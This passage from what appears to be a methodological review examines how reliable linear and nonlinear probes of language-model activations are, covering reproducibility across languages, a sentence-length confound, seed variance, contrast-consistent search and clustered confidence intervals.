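| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (0.983) | 0.703 (0.767) | 0.101 (0.625) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (1.000) | 0.762 (0.808) | 0.399 (0.683) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (0.992) | 0.598 (0.808) | 0.185 (0.625) |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 (0.967) | 0.589 (0.867) | 0.329 (0.742) |

The Yoruba probes still predicted sentiment better than chance, with every 95% interval above 0.5. But accuracy fell along with agreement, so these results aren't an example of highly accurate probes with unstable directions.

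The probes' weights are better evidence of that. The researchers also fitted probes on each half of the fifteen evaluation topics and compared their weights. For Gemma 4 12B in English, the weights from the two halves had a cosine of 0.397 at a layer where the main probe was 99% accurate. For Gemma 4 E2B in English, with activations averaged over tokens, the cosine was 0.182 and the main probe was 94% accurate. The main probe was trained on 40 pairs and the half-set probes on 28 or 32, so the half-set probes may have been a little less accurate.

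Mean differences reproduced better than weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method that the researchers could compare, and in 17 of them the interval for the gap excluded zero. One example is English in Gemma 4 E2B, with the figures of 0.858 and 0.516 given earlier. The weights depend on both the class averages and how noise in different coordinates is correlated, and about 30 pairs are too few to estimate those correlations well. The comparison somewhat favors mean differences, because the researchers chose each layer to maximize the agreement of the mean differences and tried only one penalty strength.

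More data might stabilise the Yoruba directions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising Gemma 4 E2B's agreement from 0.101 to 0.8 would take about 36 times as many topics. If the agreement were 0.302, the upper end of its interval, about nine times as many would be enough. The lower end is negative, so there may be no common direction to find.

Measured agreement can also depend on how the topics are divided between selection and evaluation. The researchers repeated the procedure with twenty different divisions. For Gemma 4 E2B in Yoruba, agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, and the procedure picked twelve different layers. For Gemma 4 12B in English with token averaging, the main division gave 0.473, the lowest of the twenty, while the median was 0.717. At the final token, agreement was higher in English than in Hausa, and higher in Hausa than in Yoruba, in all 77 complete comparisons,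 but those comparisons reuse the same texts.

Agreement was lower in the languages whose words the models split into more tokens, about 1.14 per word in English and up to 2.95 in Yoruba. The researchers don't claim that the splitting caused the lower agreement. Three languages are too few to separate it from other differences, such as the amount of training text in each language.

### A reproducible direction for sentence length

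For AfroLlama in Yoruba with token averaging, layer 2 had the highest agreement on the selection topics. This is the layer described earlier, with an agreement of 0.943 and an overlap of 0.997 with sentence length. If the researchers had chosen the layer by reliability alone, they would have used a direction that tracked length. The next candidate, with a length overlap between 0.15 and 0.20, reached an agreement of only 0.385 on the evaluation topics.

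Reliability therefore doesn't establish validity. Length can produce almost the same direction from any set of topics, and collecting more topics would make that direction more reproducible but no better as a measure of sentiment.

The averaging method may explain the overlap. The average included all tokens, even special ones such as the marker at the start of a text. In many Llama models, the first token has a very large activation from the early layers onwards. Averaging over n tokens leaves 1/n of it, so the average depends strongly on length. If annoyed messages tended to be slightly longer or shorter than pleased ones, this component could dominate the mean difference. Leaving out the first token would test this explanation.

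The researchers' length-overlap limit of 0.15 removes only the confound they measured, and the choice of limit affects the results. When they tried limits from 0.10 to 0.25, eight of the 24 combinations of model, language and token method either changed layer or went from having no acceptable layer to having one.

### Agreement between overlapping training sets

Probes that share training data will have similar directions for that reason alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* divided each task's questions into five folds and trained five probes, each on four of the folds, so any two probes shared three. The median cosine between the least similar pair's weights was 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for both models when mean differences were used instead. The paper concluded that the mean difference is a stable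 property of each task and layer, whereas the weights vary with the training questions.

Any two of these probes have three of their four training folds in common. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a direction is an average over folds, with one part common to all folds and independent noise in each. If noise makes up a share x of the direction's squared length, the expected cosines are approximately

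three of four folds shared: 1 − x/4

no folds shared: 1 − x

Pure noise would therefore give a cosine of 0.75 in the five-fold design. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to x = 0.72, which means that probes trained on separate questions would have a cosine of only 0.28. By the same conversion, 0.84 becomes 0.36 and 0.99 becomes 0.96.

These figures are rough, because regression weights aren't averages over folds. They are probably also too low, because they come from the least similar of ten pairs rather than a typical one. Still, the overlap may make the weights look much more reproducible than they are, while the mean differences remain stable after the conversion.

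A stable difference between classes doesn't guarantee a good direction for steering. In one experiment, each question had its own direction, built from the average successful and unsuccessful states in the reasoning for that question. Rotating Llama's state towards this direction at the end of a direct-answer prompt raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, though this requires knowing in advance which states lead to the right answer. When the directions were averaged over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

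In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used resampling to test whether probe directions were stable. Each of six moral categories, such as care and loyalty, had its own probe, trained on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, so each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training texts. Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs at random with replacement, retrained the probe and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original. A direction counted as stable if the mean cosine over 200 repetitions was above 0.8. In OLMo-2 1B, the means were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80 in layers 0 to 5, and above 0.8 in layers 6 to 15 with one exception.

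This procedure, called the bootstrap, has the same overlap problem. A resample contains on average 64% of the original pairs, some of them more than once, and the direction it is compared with was fitted on all of them. Suppose the pairs have nothing in common, so that the differences within them are equally long and at right angles to one another. For a mean-difference direction from n pairs, the expected cosine is then approximately

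1/√(2 − 1/n)

which is 0.71 for 32 pairs. A probe that gives repeated pairs no extra weight would reach √0.64 = 0.80. The threshold of 0.8 is therefore at the top of the range that pure noise could produce, and a mean cosine just above it is weak evidence that new pairs would give the same direction.

The probes on moral dilemmas had only 16 training pairs each, so Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, and 239 of 240 directions passed. By the formula above, a mean-difference direction that is pure noise would score about 0.72. The noise score for a trained probe depends on the training procedure, including whether the random initial weights change between runs. Researchers can measure this score by randomly swapping the moral and neutral labels within pairs and running the same bootstrap.

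Agreement was much lower in a comparison with independent texts. Reblitz-Richardson computed mean-difference directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published moral vignettes, five per category, and found cosines between 0.07 and 0.21 with the directions from the original pairs. The low cosines could come from noise, since each direction used only five vignettes, or from differences in style between vignettes and single sentences. They still show that a bootstrap on one dataset can establish little about another.

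### Cosines when activations vary in few dimensions

The usual chance level for cosine, 1/√d, applies to random directions that are equally likely to point anywhere. Mean differences and the weights of many regularised probes point mainly along dimensions in which activations vary, so comparing them with this chance level can make even a cosine of 0.07 in OLMo-2 7B look substantial.

Ying and colleagues estimated that the activations in their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two random directions within 100 equally variable dimensions have a cosine with a typical magnitude of 1/√100 = 0.1, about nine times the 0.011 expected across all 8,192. A single dominant dimension raises the typical cosine further. If it holds half the variance and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others, two random directions drawn with that variance have a typical cosine of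 about 0.34.

If OLMo's activations are similarly concentrated, the smaller cosines with the moral vignettes are no larger than expected by chance. All six cosines were positive, which would rarely happen by chance if the comparisons were independent. But the six directions within each dataset share the same neutral texts, so a general difference between moral and neutral text could make all the cosines positive. Comparing the care direction in one dataset with the loyalty direction in the other would show how much of the agreement is specific to each category.

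Plain cosine can also make similar probes look unrelated. Suppose activations have 8,192 uncorrelated dimensions, 100 with a standard deviation of 1 and the rest with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two probes have the same weights in the 100 high-variance dimensions and unrelated random weights of the same typical size in the rest. Their cosine is about 100/8,192 = 0.012, close to the usual chance level, but their scores correlate at 0.99.

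The formula given earlier for the correlation between two probes' scores avoids this problem because it weights each dimension by how much the activations vary. Ying and colleagues use the same formula, with the covariance Σ of the test activations, and call it the Mahalanobis cosine. In Llama-3.3-70B, they trained probes on one truth dataset, tested them on the others, and compared each probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the test dataset. The R² for predicting AUROC was 0.98 with the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.56 with the plain cosine. For example, a probe trained on statements true by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the plain cosine between the two datasets' directions was near zero. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain one.

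Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation for future work, but much of the relationship follows from algebra. If probe B is the best linear classifier for the test texts, Σw_B points along the difference between the class means. The formula's numerator, w_Aᵀ Σ w_B, is then proportional to the gap between the classes' mean scores on probe A. Dividing by the spread of those scores gives a standardised gap, which largely determines A's AUROC. The measure has limited practical use for predicting how well A will transfer, because training B requires labelled texts from the new dataset, and A could be tested directly on those texts.

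The correlation between two probes' scores depends on which texts are used to estimate the activation covariance Σ, so researchers should name those texts. The correlation can also be high because both probes respond to an unrelated feature, such as text length. If length accounts for most of the variance in the activations, two probes with even small weights of the same sign on length will have strongly correlated scores.

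The plain cosine is still relevant for steering. Adding a direction to the activations moves them along all of its components, including those along which the activations normally hardly vary, so two probes with almost identical scores could push the model to very different states.

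## How much a probe depends on its training seed

A probe's score and direction can change even when the facts, wordings and activations all stay the same, because many training procedures make random choices. Computers produce random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the number that starts it. Reusing a seed repeats the same choices. Depending on the code, a seed can control any of the following:

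| Random choice | What differs between seeds |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts |
| Batch order | Which texts the probe sees together, and when |
| Dropout | Which inputs or hidden units the procedure switches off at each step |
| Subsampling | Which texts enter the training set |
| Train/test split | Which contents the probe learns from and which test it |

Published figures for "variance across seeds" come from seeds that control different choices, and two standard deviations are comparable only if the same things varied. *SpanUQ* (2026) retrained its probes with five seeds and scored them on one fixed set of text spans, so only the training could vary. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the seeds controlled the splits and cross-validation folds. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) repeated one experiment with three seeds, each of which set both the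 split and the initial weights. Mechanistic Validity's *F02 — Seed Variance*, a guide to evaluating circuits (parts of a model that carry out a task), uses "seed variance" to mean variance from the random choice of test prompts.

Fixing the seed at 42 lets another researcher reproduce a score, but it gives no information about what seed 43 would have produced.

### Linear probes with a single solution

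The loss for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has exactly one lowest point. This is because the log loss is convex, which means that the loss halfway between two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their losses, and the penalty (α/2)|w|² curves upwards in every direction. Any suitable training method that runs to convergence therefore reaches the same weights, wherever it starts.

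Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted logistic regression probes of this kind to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. On fixed activations, a new seed would change the weights of such a probe by little more than rounding error. The paper's mean-difference directions don't depend on a seed, because each is just one average subtracted from another.

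Identical results across seeds are therefore no evidence that a probe is robust. They show only that the optimiser finished.

A linear probe can still vary with the seed if its training departs from this recipe. Without a penalty, each step of ordinary gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training activations to w, so any part of the initial weights at right angles to all those activations never changes and can affect the scores of new texts. Stopping early also leaves the weights partly dependent on their starting values, and small batches with a fixed step size keep the weights moving around the minimum of the loss.

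In one of Carmichael's results, the probes may have varied by seed because some had not converged. The probes were linear, with a small penalty, and trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 4,096 tokens. On Qwen 2.5 14B, after controlling for confidence and activation size, the correlation with the model's error was near 0.185 for four seeds and near 0.251 for three. The reported mean of 0.214 is not typical of either group. A penalised convex loss has a single lowest point, so at least one group of probes probably ended away from it. Running an optimiser to convergence on the same activations would test this.

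Probes trained with different seeds can also agree on a wrong value because they have too little data to find the signal. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael varied the training set from 150 to 1,000 tokens per activation dimension. Below 450, all the seeds gave similar values near the detection floor. Above 600, the value rose to about 0.215.

Probes trained with different seeds can get similar headline scores but rank tokens differently. Carmichael defines seed agreement as the average rank correlation between the token scores of every pair of probes. For Gemma 3 4B, the headline result had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across seeds, but seed agreement was 0.802. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger standard deviation, 0.012, but higher agreement, 0.994. Llama 3.2 3B, whose probes found the weakest signal, had the highest agreement of the 14 models compared, 0.998.

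### Probes with several solutions

An MLP probe has at least one hidden layer between the activations and the score, and its loss can have many minima. Some differ only in the order of the hidden units, which doesn't change any score. Others produce probes that fit the training texts equally well but score new texts differently.

An attention probe learns both how much weight to give each token and how to score the result, so probes trained with different seeds can rely on different tokens. Given "The brakes have failed and there are children in the car", one probe might rely on "failed" and another on "children".

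Bajwa and Poesio trained their attention probe with three seeds and averaged the scores. Every training step used all the texts, so the seed affected only the initial weights, not the batch order. Their intervals come from resampling the test examples and do not include variation between seeds.

Averaging the scores of three attention probes makes the result less dependent on any one seed, but the result then describes the averaged probe rather than a single one. The AUROC of the averaged scores is often higher than the average of the three AUROCs, because the probes' separate errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't improve logistic regression, since its three copies would be identical. On a set of real conversations labelled for high stakes, the averaged attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.755, and logistic regression with token averaging reached 0.774. A single attention probe might have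 been further behind.

For steering, Bajwa and Poesio averaged the three probes' weight vectors. If the vectors had equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.4, their average would have a cosine of √((1 + 2 × 0.4)/3) = 0.77 with each of them. The average could therefore point in a direction that none of the probes had learned. Reporting the three pairwise cosines would show whether it did.

### Contrast-consistent search

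Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method that Sadiekh and colleagues used, is an example of a linear probe whose loss isn't convex. It uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", an example from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). The researcher first standardises the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, which, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, removes the difference due to the answer word itself. The probe then assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

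(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one probability is close to 0 or 1. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, each term is 0.01. This is a symmetric version of the loss that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022.

For a probe without an offset, reversing w turns every probability p into 1 − p and leaves this loss unchanged, so a good direction w and its opposite −w have the same low loss. At the midpoint, w = 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The loss is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at w or −w. Training can end with either sign, and it can also settle on some other property that differs between the two versions.

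EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve CCS in 2023, reported that the method's effectiveness varied greatly across runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe could take many trials. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, measured the variation between runs with 30 initialisation seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They probed two token positions, the answer and the full stop after it. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for five of the datasets.

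| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about cities | 99% ± 0 | 99% ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% ± 0 | 87% ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79% ± 10 | 82% ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71% ± 14 | 85% ± 6 |
| RTE | 54% ± 6 | 54% ± 7 |

How much the results depended on the seed varied with the dataset and even with the token position. A standard deviation may also be a poor summary of these runs. If 27 runs reached 87% and three fell to 37%, the mean would be 82% and the standard deviation about 15 points, although no run would have scored close to 82%. Plotting all 30 results would show this split.

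Schouten and Bloem then removed each part of the loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS had worked well, dropping the confidence term cut accuracy to between 60% and 70%. This term is usually explained as a way to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, but preventing that in other ways didn't restore the accuracy. The confidence term also pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without that push, a probe can satisfy the consistency term by using a direction along which the activations vary little, so that every probability is close to 0.5.

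This led them to a version with no random start. It finds a direction along which the sum of a pair's activations, x⁺ + x⁻, varies little compared with the activations themselves. Solving this as an eigenvalue problem gives the same direction on every run, apart from its sign. With activations taken at the full stop, the two variants they tested reached 99% on city facts and 93% on Amazon reviews, about the same as the median CCS run.

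An older method, which takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, also gives the same answer every time. Despite this repeatability, its accuracy at the full stop was only 51% on city facts and 53% on Amazon reviews. EleutherAI extended the method with terms for agreement between paraphrases and for labelled examples. In a test of transfer to harder questions and untruthful contexts, the extended method's best settings averaged an AUROC of 0.648, against 0.63 for a mean-difference direction.

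A probe trained without a random start still depends on its data. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was unreliable on datasets that did not isolate a single contrasting feature. When two directions satisfy the criterion almost equally well, changing a few texts could make the method switch from one to the other.

### Varying one source at a time

The code should give each random choice its own generator. With one shared generator, drawing different initial weights could also change the split. Bajwa and Poesio seed every random step at the point of use, so rerunning or reordering parts of the program leaves the splits unchanged.

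For an MLP probe on the invented dataset, the researcher can then proceed as follows.

1. Fix the training and test facts and retrain with different initial weights.
2. Fix the initial weights and retrain on different splits, always keeping the twelve texts about a fact together.
3. Change the initial weights and the split together.

Batch order and dropout can stay fixed throughout or have runs of their own. For each set of K runs, the seed variance is

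s² = Σ(xₖ − x̄)² / (K − 1)

where xₖ is the score of run k and x̄ is the mean. The researcher should report each standard deviation s separately, with the number of runs and what varied.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points across initial weights and 2.0 points across splits. If the two effects are independent and add, varying both should give √(0.5² + 2.0²) = 2.1 points. A clearly larger result would suggest that the initial weights matter more on some splits than on others, and step 1 would then need repeating on several splits. The 2.0 points across splits also include variation across training samples.

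The three-seed replication in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives only the combined figure for variation in accuracy. This was deliberate, because the study's decision rule depended on the overall variation. But readers can't tell from a combined figure whether averaging several probes or collecting more data would help more.

Running the same seed twice gives a baseline, because any difference between the two runs is variation that no seed controls. Such differences can arise because GPU arithmetic doesn't always produce the same last digits.

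A researcher comparing two probing methods should use the same splits for both and look at the difference within each run. Mechanistic Validity treats a ranking as meaningful only if the difference has the same sign for every seed. This test is weak when there are few seeds. Two equally good methods would pass it by chance 25% of the time with three independent seeds, but almost never with 20.

### How many seeds a standard deviation needs

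A standard deviation from a few seeds is a very rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s√((K − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((K − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where χ²₀.₉₇₅ and χ²₀.₀₂₅ are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For an observed standard deviation of 1 point, this gives:

| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
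|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 points |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 points |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 points |

Three seeds can show that a probe is very unstable, but they can't show that it is stable. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which probes language models for syntax, reports three training seeds for each of seven models, with standard deviations from 0.000 to 0.064. The largest is for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, where the probe's accuracies were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. That standard deviation is calculated by dividing by K, the number of seeds. Using K − 1 instead gives 0.079, with an interval for the true standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.50, which is too wide to rule out much.

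Llama-3.2-1B Instruct varied least across seeds, scoring 0.625 with all three, but the three probes may still have made different mistakes. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items, and with so few items different probes could easily get the same total. Single-seed comparisons are also unreliable here. With the seed used for the main results, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B was about 10 points ahead of the instruction-tuned version, but with another seed the two tied at 0.896.

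Pooling variances across conditions helps when each condition has only a few seeds. The pooled variance is the average of the conditions' variances, each weighted by K − 1, where K is the condition's number of seeds. Ten conditions with three seeds each have 20 degrees of freedom, the same as a single condition with 21 seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pooled variances across separately trained language models and applied the result to models with only one training run. Pooling assumes that every condition has the same true variance, which would be a poor assumption if some probes had convex training losses and others didn't.

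### Larger differences on unfamiliar data

Seeds tend to matter more when the test data differ from the training data. *SpanUQ* scored five seeds on a fixed set and found a standard deviation in AUROC of between 0.005 and 0.017. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested SAPLMA, a small neural network that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, and found that scores varied more across seeds as the test data moved further from the training data. It used the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of answers by uncertainty and 1 for a perfect one. When the test task differed from the training task, the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 after averaging over three.

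The study describes this variance as low and reports its main results from one seed. If three independent results each have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard deviation of 0.058, so averaging alone should produce about the smaller figure. That figure supports the averaged results, but a spread of 0.10 is large compared with single-seed scores of 0.35 to 0.63 on one dataset.

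*The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar pattern with seeds that changed the splits. The standard deviation of the probe's AUROC was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models, but it was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on some transfers between datasets. This is probably because the training texts determine the probe's weights only along directions in which those texts vary. If a new dataset varies along other directions, the weights along those directions begin to affect the scores. A seed study should therefore include the data on which people will use the probe.

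### Reporting the best seed

The best of several runs overstates how well a probe typically performs. For normally distributed scores, the best of 5 seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. Reporting only the best run therefore favours unstable methods. If two probes both average 85% but have standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 points, their best runs out of 20 will average about 85.4% and 88.7%.

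Some seeds produce better probes, so choosing among them can be worthwhile. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 100 seeds for each kind of probe and kept the one with the lowest loss on separate validation data. The validation and test prompts came from different distributions, yet the selected probes also did better on the test set. The differences between seeds were larger for non-linear probes.

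If the seed is chosen on the test data, part of the best seed's lead comes from luck with those particular texts. Let τ² be the variance of the seeds' true accuracies and σ² the variance of the test noise that differs between them. On new texts, the best seed's expected lead is only τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its lead on the test data, which is the same formula as for reliability. If the seeds' measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and half of their variance is noise, the best of 20 seeds will appear 1.9 points better than average but really be only about 0.9 points better.

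What to report depends on what the probe is for. Someone deploying a monitor needs the chosen probe's accuracy on fresh data. A claim about what a model's activations contain should rest on the mean and spread of scores across all seeds, since the best seed may have scored well because of a lucky initialization. If the final probe is the best of 100 seeds, every method it is compared with should also get 100 attempts.

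Choosing a layer with a single seed can introduce the same bias. *Encoded but Not Decoded* reports its main results for one seed, using the layer and feature setting that were best for that seed. Carmichael used one seed to shortlist layers and seven others both to choose among those layers and to compute the result. Any bias from reusing the seven seeds should be small, because the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in the models Carmichael checked.

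### The language model's own seed

Retraining a probe leaves the language model unchanged, but the model's own training also used random initial weights and a random data order. Another training run could have produced a model that represents the same information less clearly. *MultiContrievers* (2024) compared text-retrieval models that differed only in the seeds for the underlying model's initial weights and for shuffling the training data. The models reached the same training accuracy, but their performance varied widely on individual benchmark datasets, and no seed was consistently best.

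*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trained three kinds of image model with three seeds each and fitted probes to their frozen representations. Probes on averaged image patches had an accuracy of 51.5% ± 2.9 for the I-JEPA method and 43.2% ± 0.2 for MAE. Retraining only the probe on a single I-JEPA model could not have revealed the variation between I-JEPA models.

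Whether the model's own training seed matters depends on the claim. A claim about the released Llama-3.1-8B concerns one set of weights, so the model's seed is a fixed part of the protocol. If the claim is about an architecture or a training method, it also covers models that nobody has trained yet, and each model seed counts as a replicate.

Carmichael compared probes on Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, using seven training seeds for each model. The correlation with the model's error ranged from 0.225 to 0.288 for Qwen and from 0.084 to 0.102 for Llama. If the models were equivalent, the two ranges would fail to overlap only 2 times in 3,432, so luck in training the probes is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the comparison includes only one model from each family, so it can't show that the families differ. When Carmichael tested for differences between families using one average per model,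 the p-value was 0.053.

The same limit applies to the most precise result in the study. Twenty seeds on GPT-2 gave a mean of 0.282, with a 95% interval from 0.2817 to 0.2827. Carmichael notes that the interval reflects only variation in the probe's initialisation, with the activations and dataset held fixed. Moving from layer 11 to layer 8 raised the result to 0.288, a shift six times the width of the interval.

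## Computing an interval that covers content, wording and seed

Carmichael's narrow interval from twenty GPT-2 seeds covered only variation in the probe's starting weights. An interval for a claim about other facts and wordings must also include variation in both.

### What the ± can mean

Suppose a probe run with five seeds has accuracies of 83.7%, 84.5%, 85.0%, 85.5% and 86.3% on the invented dataset. At least four measures of uncertainty could accompany the mean of 85.0%.

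| Measure | Value | What it describes | Effect of more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.0 point | How much accuracy typically varies from seed to seed | Settles near a fixed value |
| Standard error | 0.4 points | How far the mean of these five is likely to be from the mean of all possible seeds | Shrinks |
| 95% confidence interval | 83.8% to 86.2% | Plausible values for the mean of all possible seeds | Shrinks |
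| Observed range | 83.7% to 86.3% | The lowest and highest of the five results | Stays the same or widens |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean. The multiplier 2.78 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only five values. With many seeds, the multiplier approaches 1.96. If researchers repeated the study many times with new seeds, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

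Repeating a run doesn't always provide a new sample. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared two ways of finding the parts of a model that respond to the number of symbols in a prompt. They tested four orderings of the symbols. In three of them, every prompt with the same counts was identical, so they reported the differences between the methods (0.006, 0.030 and 0.031) without intervals. The random ordering produced distinct prompts that they could resample, and the difference there was 0.039, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.065.

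### Twelve texts about one fact

A text scores 1 if the probe labels it correctly and 0 if not. At 85% accuracy, these scores have a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. If the 600 test texts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.1275/600) = 1.46 points, and the 95% interval would be ±2.9 points.

But the test set has twelve texts about each fact, and a probe that gets one of them wrong will often get others wrong too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between contents. With m texts per content, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

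design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With twelve texts per fact and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.3 ≈ 2.07, which widens the interval to ±5.9 points. The 600 texts give about as much information as 140 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error of language-model benchmark scores by 3.05 on DROP, 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H. MGSM is the most similar of the three to a set of paraphrases, because it contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages. Its ratio corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. A value of 0.3 is therefore plausible for reworded facts, although Miller scored a model's answers rather than a probe's.

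Probes with the same accuracy can have different intraclass correlations. One of the probes described earlier got 42 facts right in all twelve texts, one right in six of them, and seven wrong in all twelve. Its intraclass correlation is about 0.96, and its interval is ±9.8 points. If the same number of errors were scattered at random over the texts, the interval would be close to ±2.9 points.

Researchers can get the clustered interval without estimating ρ. They average the twelve scores for each fact, then divide the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50. When facts have different numbers of texts, Miller's clustered formula applies:

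SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here n is the number of texts, s_ic is the score on text i about content c, and s̄ is the overall mean. If the texts about a fact tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations from the mean add up instead of cancelling before the sum is squared.

An alternative to Miller's formula is a mixed-effects model, which gives each content its own random shift. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the two approaches match when texts are equally correlated within every cluster. If some clusters are more repetitive than others, Miller's formula still estimates the correct variance, while the mixed-effects model uses one pooled value for all clusters.

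### Adding wordings and seeds

The clustered interval treats the six wordings and the probe seed as fixed. To include them, a researcher can treat each score as a sum of separate effects:

score = overall mean + content + wording + seed + residual

The residual includes everything else, such as one fact being unusually hard in one wording. If the effects are independent, each contributes its variance divided by the number of units averaged. Suppose the invented dataset has the following variances, which again add up to 0.1275.

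| Source | Variance | Units averaged | Contribution to the variance of the mean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.03825 | 50 | 0.000765 | 70.7% |
| Wording | 0.0009 | 6 | 0.000150 | 13.9% |
| Seed | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.000020 | 1.8% |
| Residual | 0.08825 | 600 | 0.000147 | 13.6% |

The contributions add up to 0.001082, so the standard error is 3.29 points and the interval is ±6.45 points. An interval based only on the five seeds would be ±0.9 points with the normal multiplier or ±1.2 with the t multiplier, which is at least five times too narrow for a claim about other facts and wordings. For a converged logistic regression, the seed interval would have zero width.

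The raw spread across wordings overstates the wording variance because each wording's accuracy comes from only 100 test texts. In this example, the six accuracies have an expected variance of 0.0009 + 0.08825/100 = 0.0018, or a standard deviation of 4.2 points, whereas the standard deviation due to wording alone is 3.0 points. Subtracting the residual variance divided by 100 corrects for this. For the variance across fact averages, the amount to subtract is the residual variance divided by 12. If the result is negative, researchers usually set it to zero and report that they did.

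This calculation should include only replicates, so the wordings must be interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content and answer format. It recommends reporting the effects of fixed choices, such as the model and the scoring method, as a sensitivity analysis alongside the main estimate.

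The interval of ±6.45 still doesn't include variation from the 50 training facts. It also doesn't show how well the probe would handle an unfamiliar wording, because the probe was trained on all six wordings. Measuring that requires testing the probe on wordings left out of its training data.

### Where more data would help

| Change to the invented study | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None: 50 test facts, 6 wordings, 5 seeds | ±6.45 points |
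| 50 seeds | ±6.39 points |
| 12 wordings | ±5.99 points |
| 100 test facts | ±4.90 points |

Training 45 more probes narrows the interval by only 0.06 points. Doubling the wordings and doubling the facts each add 600 test texts, but doubling the facts narrows the interval more than three times as much. One extra wording reduces the variance more than one extra fact does, but it requires 100 new test texts rather than 12, so new facts reduce the variance about 3.5 times as much per text.

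Adding facts can't remove the uncertainty from wordings and seeds. With six wordings and five seeds, the interval would still be ±2.6 points even if the number of facts were unlimited. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit in benchmarks judged by language models. Adding judges reduces the error caused by a judge's bias towards certain systems, but adding test items doesn't.

A small study sometimes makes it easy to find the largest source of uncertainty. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) measured how changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, affected a judge's sensitivity to the wording of its prompt. For the Qwen judge, the standard error was 0.0084 from the choice of items and 0.0027 from the choice of prompts. If these two errors are independent, items account for 91% of the combined variance, and removing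 the prompt uncertainty would narrow the interval by only about 5%.

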